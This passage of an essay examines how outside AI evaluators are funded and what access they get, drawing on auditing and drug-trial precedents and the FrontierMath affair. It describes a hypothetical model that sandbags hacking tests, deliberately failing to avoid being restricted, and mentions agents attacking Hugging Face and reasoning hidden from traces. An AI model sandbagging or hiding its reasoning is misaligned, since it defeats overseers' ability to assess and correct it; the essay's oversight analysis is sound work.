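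Sismondo argues that the difference must come from industry bias, since other funders have no consistent reason to favour one result. I don't think this quite follows, because companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. But that could not easily explain another of Cochrane's findings, that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Choosing promising drugs should lead to better results, but it shouldn't make the conclusions more favourable than those results.

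According to Sismondo, companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the clinical trials they pay for, even when the named authors are academics. Such a trial is closer to a developer's own system card than to a report by an outside evaluator who charges a fee. More recent data are consistent with the idea that control matters as well as payment, but cannot confirm it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. Trials with a company employee among the authors also had favourable results more often than those without, by about the same margin. Because the medical evidence reflects payment and control together, an evaluator that takes a fee but keeps control of its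 methods and text might favour its client less often than these trials favour their sponsors.

### Enron and the rating agencies

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to hire an outside auditor at their own expense. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, criticized this arrangement because auditors are supposed to represent investors but are "hired, paid, and even fired by the organizations that they audit".

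The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services. Such double roles were normal at the time. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that by 1999 services other than auditing brought in 66% of the big accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. When the SEC proposed to restrict such services in 2000, Enron's chairman sent it a letter, written by Andersen's lead auditor at Enron, defending Andersen's double role as valuable to investors.

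Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The group objected to Enron's accounting, but Andersen's leaders overruled it. Bazerman and Lowenstein's *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* describes how partners at another auditing firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, regularly held investments in companies the firm audited, even though the rules plainly forbade this and the partners knew regulators would be looking.

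Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and punish auditors, increased the penalties for fraud, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Moore and colleagues thought the law was too weak. The ban left out tax services, and the board could grant exemptions. The lead partner on an audit had to change every five years, but the company could keep the same firm and still paid it. Congress added checks and penalties, as Gujarat had, but did not assign auditors at random or pay them from a central pool.

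The evidence that fees bias auditors is mixed. Moore and colleagues cite three studies from 2002 to 2004 in which high consulting fees seemed to make auditors more lenient, and six from the same years to show that this conclusion is controversial. Research was inconclusive on whether bigger audit firms resist pressure better and whether changing firms regularly improves audits. Companies are more likely to replace their auditor after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to hold back, but the evidence that they hold back for this reason was only indirect.

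One reason for the confusion is that these questions are hard to study. Researchers can't normally assign auditors to companies at random, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in many ways. The true state of a company's accounts is also much harder to measure than the dust in a chimney. The accounting scholar Nelson argued that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier. That may be right, but it is a judgment about what to do under uncertainty and doesn't settle how fees affect auditors' reports.

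Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison. Companies and banks that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how safe those bonds are, and before the 2008 financial crisis agencies gave top ratings to many complex securities that later lost most of their value. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team that monitored securities internally judged them more accurately than the team closer to the agency's customers. The size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This comes close to testing whether ratings depend on who pays, though companies that bring an agency more business may also differ in other ways. In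 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to demand payment up front, but issuers continued to pay them.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Koivula and Tlaie, who work on AI policy, write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that Andersen, Enron's auditor, saw signs of fraud and ignored them to keep a valuable client. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception, and that most auditors who go easy on a client sincerely believe they are being fair.

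Psychological research finds that people with a stake in a conclusion notice evidence for it more readily and examine evidence against it more critically, even when they are trying to be impartial. Experiments suggest that professional auditors do this too. This suggests that an auditor who spends years with a client, or hopes for a job there, will tend to read unclear figures the way the client does.

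Small concessions can then add up to corruption without the auditor ever deciding to become corrupt. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was a mistake. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about Andersen, without direct evidence of what its auditors were thinking.

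Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman later tested part of the theory in experiments (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010). Being on one side of a dispute influenced people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public statements also matched their private ones, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments.

If this account is right, some popular remedies won't work well. Harsher punishment for fraud doesn't deter someone who thinks they are being honest. Investigators won't find an incriminating email, because there was no corrupt intention to write down. Disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse, since advisers may then feel freer to give biased advice. Moore and colleagues instead propose that auditors sell nothing but audits, serve a fixed term during which the client cannot fire them, and never take jobs with companies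 they audit.

The misreporting in Gujarat looks deliberate rather than unconscious. An auditor who reports a measurement without taking it knows what they are doing, and the same firms became much more accurate as soon as their incentives changed. The experiment is good evidence that changing incentives can reduce deliberate misreporting. It is less informative about honest experts who interpret ambiguous results generously, and I suspect that is the more common danger among AI evaluators.

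### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator makes many choices that resemble those in a drug trial. It decides how long a model may work on a task, which tools the model gets, and how many attempts count. If it gives the model poor tools, it will underestimate the model's dangerous abilities, even though every number in its report may be correct. The medical evidence is a reason to read the methods and results of such a report before trusting its conclusion, and to ask who made these choices.

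Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. They therefore want auditors to produce their own assessments instead of judging whether the client's are acceptable. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with the company's own argument. That is the riskier approach by this reasoning, but METR still found serious faults. METR produced its own estimate for its November 2026 assessment.

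Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. AI has few settled standards of this kind. Koivula and Tlaie wrote in 2025 that people still had to work out how to conduct assessments and what counts as sufficient evidence. Voluntary standards such as AEF-1 now cover some aspects of how evaluators operate, but there is no agreed number above which a model is too dangerous. METR's analyses of Anthropic's progress gave very different answers, and anyone rewarding evaluators for accuracy would have to know which was right. A second evaluator could still repeat the first one's tests. That would catch invented results, but it would be less useful against a generous interpretation, which is also where unconscious bias can have the most influence.

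The number of potential clients matters too. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that falls out with one loses a large share of its potential clients. Random assignment would help less, because the same few evaluators and developers would keep being paired. It might also waste effort, since evaluators need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for longer than a year. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay AI assessors, much like Gujarat's central pool.

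Paying auditors from a central pool works in Gujarat because the law lets them into the factory. An AI evaluator may take no fee and still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. If it expects to lose that permission after a harsh report, it has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who fears losing a contract. None of these studies tested inspectors who work for free but can only enter by invitation, so they don't show how much of the problem disappears when an evaluator like METR refuses payment.

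## How do outside safety organizations pay their way?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money needs another source of income, which for METR is donations. Other organizations combine donations with paid work for developers, and some depend on fees or on investors who expect a profit. The important differences are how much a developer could reduce an organization's income if the developer disliked a report, and what the developer gets for any money it pays.

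### Donations

METR's named donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED, the conference organization), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some of its money comes from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute is a donor, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees. Without the words "at the direction of", those employees could still support METR through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's suggestions.

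METR used to be less strict about donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, people whose wealth depended on developers could have supplied nearly half of METR's budget. The current rule on METR's website does not mention former employees, who may still own shares in the developers.

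METR accepts free use of developers' models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all provided, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. A developer that disliked a report couldn't cut METR's income, but it could start charging METR to use its models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) sets a different limit on whose money it accepts. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded it to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. It is mainly a think tank, though it plans some pilot audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives. Brundage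 told Kahn that such donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want developers held to account.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no single donor supplies most of AVERI's money and that five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had offered it credits for using their models. *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Brundage, puts the number at six developers and adds that AVERI avoids taking cash from them.

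A gift from an AI developer's employee gives the developer little power over AVERI, since the developer can't easily stop it. An employee who funds an institute that wants their employer audited is probably not trying to protect the company's share price. Such gifts would still look bad if AVERI audited that company and reported no problems. They matter less while AVERI mostly writes about how others should audit.

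AVERI also has a donor with a commercial interest in its cause. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI systems and writes standards for them, and Brundage told Kahn that the company values auditing for checking compliance with those standards. An insurer loses money when an auditor misses a danger, so it has good reason to want accurate audits. It also gains if more companies decide they need audits, whether or not the audits make anyone safer.

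Nonprofits that don't evaluate frontier models have chosen both looser and stricter funding rules. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft were early funders of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and civil society groups. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company can't pay for a particular project and gain undue influence over the agenda. A company could still stop giving if it disliked the agenda. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, has refused corporate funding since mid-2022.

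### Paid work beside donations

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and tests models, charges developers but limits how much it depends on them. Its policy, stated in *We are committed to transparency*, lets for-profit AI developers supply at most 10% of its yearly revenue in total, so it could survive the loss of any of them. It can afford this limit because of its donors, who committed over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

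The cap protects FAR.AI from financial pressure but not from confidentiality clauses. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish general insights, and it refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting on publicly available models. But it signs nondisclosure agreements that often prevent it from speaking publicly about its tests of unreleased models. A developer that provides 2% of FAR.AI's income can therefore keep an alarming result private, at least until the model is released.

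Epoch AI, the research institute that created the index behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, also gets its income mainly from donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work since 2024 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch AI publishes the amounts of most donations but gives only the client, year and subject of its work with companies, so a reader can't calculate how much of its income comes from each developer.

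Before Epoch AI accepts a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, because otherwise its donors would be subsidizing the client. FAR.AI gives the same reason for charging market rates. Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath gave it good reason to think about these conditions.

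### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The problems were new and unpublished, so that no model could have been trained on the answers. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems under nondisclosure agreements. It also told the mathematicians not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by a contractor who goes by Meemi.

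Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented its model o3, which had scored just over 25%. Epoch AI had said that earlier models scored below 2%, according to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Also on 20 December, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI did not say what OpenAI had received in return, and Meemi complained in January 2025 that Epoch AI had not told the contractors about the funding even then.

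Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the full arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that was still unfinished, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test its models on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while its competitors depended on Epoch AI to test theirs.

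OpenAI also controlled when the public learned of its role. Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose it before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the launch of o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them and never named the company. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologized in reply to Meemi and wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition.

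The secrecy made it harder to judge o3's score of 25%, which came from a test OpenAI had run itself. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, quotes a comment in which Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, acknowledged that Epoch AI had not yet verified the score. Glazer personally believed it, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

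According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If its researchers test twenty experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, the final model will do well partly because they selected it for this test, and the score will overstate its ability on other problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and its critics did not show otherwise.

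Some commenters cared less about the score than about the purpose of the work. They suspected that many mathematicians had contributed to help warn the world about dangerous abilities. If so, those mathematicians had unknowingly helped a developer measure, and so perhaps accelerate, its own progress. They could have refused if they had been told who was paying.

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It did not promise to stop taking commissions. OpenAI had by then ordered another set of harder problems, and it paid for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, including an audit of the data. Epoch AI now lists these projects publicly and has found other funders for parts of the work, such as Schmidt Sciences, which funded a pilot that uses open mathematical problems.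 The main change is that readers who see an OpenAI model's FrontierMath score can now find out that OpenAI paid for the benchmark.

### Fees and investors

Some evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, which benchmarks models, has venture funding, and Irregular sells security testing. Such a company's incentive to please developers depends largely on who its customers are. A business choosing between two models wants a strict tester, while a developer that needs a test report before a launch may prefer a lenient one. Investors also press these companies to grow, and those that test frontier models for their developers have only a handful of possible clients.

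Apollo Research joined this group after starting as a nonprofit. It began under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on a project's behalf. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was an early supporter, and one of its grants, described in *Apollo Research General Support*, was worth about $2.2 million. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but also commits to a public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

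Apollo now has three sources of funding. Developers pay for evaluations, and philanthropists still support its governance work and some of its research. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y have funded a separate product team, which builds tools that monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents.

Under its rules for evaluations, Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of that company. It also refuses grants and investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules, which Apollo published two months before it announced the change, do not mention product sales. Apollo wants its first product customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include developers whose models it evaluates.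 If one of them became a big customer, a harsh evaluation could cost Apollo more than an evaluation fee. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited Enron and also sold it consulting.

Apollo has tried to guard against this with a "mission seat" on its board. Its holder must be independent of both Apollo and its funders, and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is the first to hold the seat. The board has three seats, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him on an ordinary decision. Apollo plans to add a second mission seat if the board grows to six.

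### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Evaluators have objected in an open letter to such double relationships. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

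Faculty's staff may be honest and good at their work, but Anthropic could end their contract over a damaging report, and the joint business might suffer too. Managers elsewhere in Accenture would then have a reason to complain about Faculty even if Anthropic said nothing. A small firm that did only evaluations would at least not face pressure from other parts of the business.

Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding embedded evaluators are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work. The White House accord that developers signed in September 2026 calls for independent assessments, but Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and could benefit from stricter rules on who may do such work, but this does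 not make her description of the accord wrong. Either an arrangement like Accenture's or one like METR's could satisfy the accord.

A developer may also have some influence over evaluators that work for free. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final text.

The table compares what a developer could withhold from each organization. It leaves out access to unreleased models, which a developer can deny any of them.

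| Organization | Money from developers or their staff | What a displeased developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free use of models |
| AVERI | Gifts from non-executive employees, no company cash | Free use of models |
| FAR.AI | Fees, up to 10% of revenue | A small part of its income |
| Epoch AI | Fees for listed projects | Future projects |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Evaluation fees and possible product sales |
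| Accenture (Faculty) | Direct funding from Anthropic | The evaluation contract and joint business |

### Donors with a stake in developers

An organization that takes no money from developers may still depend on people who own part of one. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. We can't tell from a 2021 investment what any of them owns now, but these three funders support much of the field. METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI all receive money from Schmidt Sciences, and also either from the Survival and Flourishing Fund or on its recommendation. Coefficient Giving supports AVERI, Epoch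 AI and FAR.AI.

Epoch AI depends especially heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, whose grants total about $48 million, or roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. No developer on Epoch AI's client list is likely to have comparable power over its budget.

None of this shows that a donor has softened a finding. People who wanted only to protect their shares would be unlikely to fund organizations that look for faults in the company. A more plausible worry is that people who invested in Anthropic because they thought a careful developer could make AI safer will tend to fund researchers who agree. Researchers who think no company should build frontier AI systems might then find it harder to raise money. This would affect which questions get studied more than it would affect the findings, and a rule against gifts from employees would not prevent it.

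Employees' wealth could soon become more important, because Anthropic's planned public listing would make it much easier for its staff to sell shares and give the money away. Many of them care about AI safety, so outside safety organizations are obvious recipients. If an evaluator got 40% of its budget from one developer's staff and published a report that halved the developer's share price, its donors would have much less to give the next year. The evaluator's managers would notice this even if nobody threatened them. METR's rule avoids the problem, but METR must then turn this money away just as there may be far more of it.

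Outside organizations can also own shares. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will rise if AI advances quickly, which is when its work will matter most and it will have the most use for money. This is a sensible financial hedge, but it also means that Epoch AI benefits from investors' optimism about AI while publishing data that investors use. Choosing a fund that excludes AI companies would remove both the conflict of interest and the hedge.

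### The case for letting developers pay

The strongest argument for taking developers' money is that developers create the risk. Most people think that a factory, rather than a charity, should pay to have the factory's emissions measured. By the same reasoning, a company that earns billions from a model should pay to find out whether the model is dangerous. If donors pay for an evaluation that the developer needed anyway, they save the developer money and have less left for work that nobody else will fund.

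Developers can also pay for far more work than donors can. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for a large system of assessments. A donor can lose interest or change priorities, but a legal or contractual duty to pay for assessments would last as long as companies kept building models. If every frontier developer had to undergo regular audits, foundations would seem to have little reason to pay for all of them.

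German boiler inspection is a good precedent for letting the owners of dangerous machines pay for inspections. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into TÜV, the inspection system that now covers cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to do something similar before a disaster forces them to.

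METR has a different reason to prefer donations. It says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising. A developer that pays for an assessment normally decides what it covers, and few developers would pay for a study that might embarrass them. So even someone who strongly believes developers should be made to pay for routine testing could want donors to fund the research that no client would order.

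### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a way to use developers' money without letting developers choose who gets it. Each company would pay a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. A company that spent $19 billion a year would contribute about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie chose amounts in the range of what large American companies typically pay their financial auditors. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

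An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, based on criteria such as experience and good security, and would select and pay the assessors itself. It would move them to another company after a set period so that they did not grow too close to one developer. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

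This should remove the most direct pressure, because an assessor who criticized Anthropic would lose no fee from it and would get the next assignment from the fund. A developer also couldn't choose the most lenient assessor, as factories in Gujarat could under the old system.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring together the fund's founding members and provide its first money. If the Forum also had much say over who ran the fund or who counted as an assessor, developers would regain as a group some of the influence they gave up individually. The contributions would need a legal basis, because a company that can stop paying whenever it likes can threaten the fund the way it now threatens an evaluator. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for setting contributions, because a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud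 company may spend little on data centers, however dangerous its models are.

A single fund would also become very powerful. At present, an evaluator that loses one developer's contract can look for another client or a donor. If one fund paid for nearly all assessments, an evaluator it rejected might have to close, even if the fund's managers had misjudged a new method. Separate donations for research would reduce this danger.

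Koivula and Tlaie recognize that assessors also need sufficient access, and suggest secure environments where outsiders could examine a model but not copy it. But a fund with no legal powers could only ask a developer to provide such an environment.

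## How much can outsiders see of the models and the companies?

An assessor with a secure income still needs access to the evidence. Evaluators of the leading models have mostly relied on black-box access, which means giving a model questions and reading its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, so a model may pass every test and still fail on a question nobody asked. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access to the model's inner workings, such as its weights, and "outside-the-box" access to the company's records of how it trained, tested and deployed the model. They also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

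In practice, developers grant more levels of access than these, and not always in order. An evaluator may read internal documents about a model without being allowed to test it.

### What an evaluator can establish at each level

Anybody with an account can test the public product. A single transcript of a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent proves that its safeguards can fail. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the product combines a model with filters that screen questions and answers, and the tester can't tell whether the model could have given the answer. The developer can also change the model or the filters at any time, and then nobody can repeat the test.

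An evaluator with access to an unreleased model can find a danger while the developer still has time to fix it or delay the launch. But the result applies to the version tested, which may not be the one customers get. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 both early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in training) and the final candidates for launch. No evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks.

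Some evaluators get far less time. The British state institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and its American counterpart had a week, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Apollo Research received its first version of the model twelve days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

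A few evaluators also get a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls a "helpful-only" model. Testing it shows what a criminal could do with the model after getting around its safeguards. Switching off only the filters shows less, because the model itself may still refuse. OpenAI describes a panel of experts who tried a helpful-only model on their own biological scenarios and scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

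Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful with this kind of access. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (linked from *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI has promised to review how it decides on outside testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards.

Reasoning traces help an evaluator find out why a model gave an answer. Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary nonprofit that tests hacking, gets a helpful-only version of an unreleased model but can't see its traces. The model completes 6 of 40 hacking tasks. Fernhill can report this score and the test conditions, but it can't conclude that the model is bad at hacking, because the model may have recognized the test and failed tasks on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

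Now the developer lets Fernhill read the traces from the same 40 attempts. In 11 of the failures, the model writes that a high score might lead the developer to restrict it, then submits a command it has just identified as wrong. Fernhill could only have guessed from the answers alone that the model was sandbagging, but it can now conclude that it was, and that the score of 6 probably understates its ability. If the model could have completed all 11 of those tasks, its true score would be 17.

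If all 34 failures looked like honest attempts, the conclusion that the model wasn't sandbagging would be weaker, because it might have done so without writing about it. Fernhill would have to ask how the developer's training had affected the traces, as METR did in its 2025 review of Anthropic, so an evaluator with a full set of traces can still depend on the company's training records.

During testing before GPT-5's release, OpenAI gave several organizations direct access to reasoning traces. OpenAI says this allowed assessors to identify sandbagging or scheming that they might otherwise have missed.

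Access to the weights allows different experiments. Evaluators can calculate which changes to a question are most likely to break the safeguards, instead of guessing. They can record the activity inside the model while it answers and look for signs that it has recognized a test. They can also fine-tune the model. If Fernhill trained the model briefly on correct solutions to other hacking tasks and its score rose from 6 to 20, that would be strong evidence that ordinary testing had missed abilities the model already had.

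Evaluators can do this without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could let auditors run such experiments on the developers' own machines, which reduces the risk of theft. Developers sometimes also offer fine-tuning as a service, but they can restrict what customers train the model to do.

Some experiments are too large for most outsiders to run, even if they have the model's weights. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the work. OpenAI says it changed the final procedure because of their feedback. This kind of review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers have to trust that the company reported the results correctly.

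The last level, access to internal data, documents and staff, lets an evaluator examine the company as well as the model, including how the company trained the model, what employees use it for, whether anyone reads the alarms from the monitoring systems, and whether the company's public claims match its private ones. For its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

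Interviews are useful partly because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An evaluator can have this level of access but too little time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

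### The secrecy that comes with access

Outsiders who see confidential material have to protect it, which restricts what they can say. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When it gets access to an unreleased model, it assigns an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on the evaluation can see the model's output, and they use the codename even in conversations where everyone knows which model they mean. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

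METR also tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Staff may compare published results, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that one developer is far behind another. METR treats even confirming that it lacks access to a model as a slip, because people could work out from such denials which models it does have. These rules seem necessary, since a developer would be foolish to show an unreleased model to people who gossip about it. But they mean that the outsiders who know most about a company are often the least free to talk about it. An organization that wants to criticize developers quickly and bluntly may be better off without access to their non-public information.

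### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. Evaluators are supposed to see, on the public's behalf, the evidence that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA describes:

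- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second tier they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact some of it, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- The third tier gives evaluators access similar to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights to publish.

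METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). This puts the six in a much better position than evaluators who learn about a problem only if they already know to ask about it.

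METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the model's architecture. The first two exclusions are unsurprising, because customers haven't agreed to let METR read their conversations and a company could lose legal protection for its lawyers' advice by sharing it. They still leave gaps, because customers' conversations show how people actually misuse a model.

Anthropic has partly solved the problem of letting outsiders study customer data. Its *Enabling independent research* describes how METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with a tool designed to protect users' privacy. Each group chose its own questions. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its usage rules. This approach lets researchers see general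 patterns of use, but is probably less useful for investigating what a particular customer did.

The exclusion of architecture, the design of the model itself, could become more important. Evaluators rely heavily on reasoning traces, and a developer could someday build a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Evaluators who don't know the design might then trust the traces too much. There is no evidence that this has happened at Anthropic, and an evaluator might notice it from experiments anyway, but an outside safety assessment should be able to check for it.

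Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't tell its regulator to leave, whereas Anthropic wrote the tiers and decides who is in each one.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies and tests the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company specializing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI said the four would get some of the same resources as its researchers, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems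 and discussions with staff. What each one gets depends on its task.

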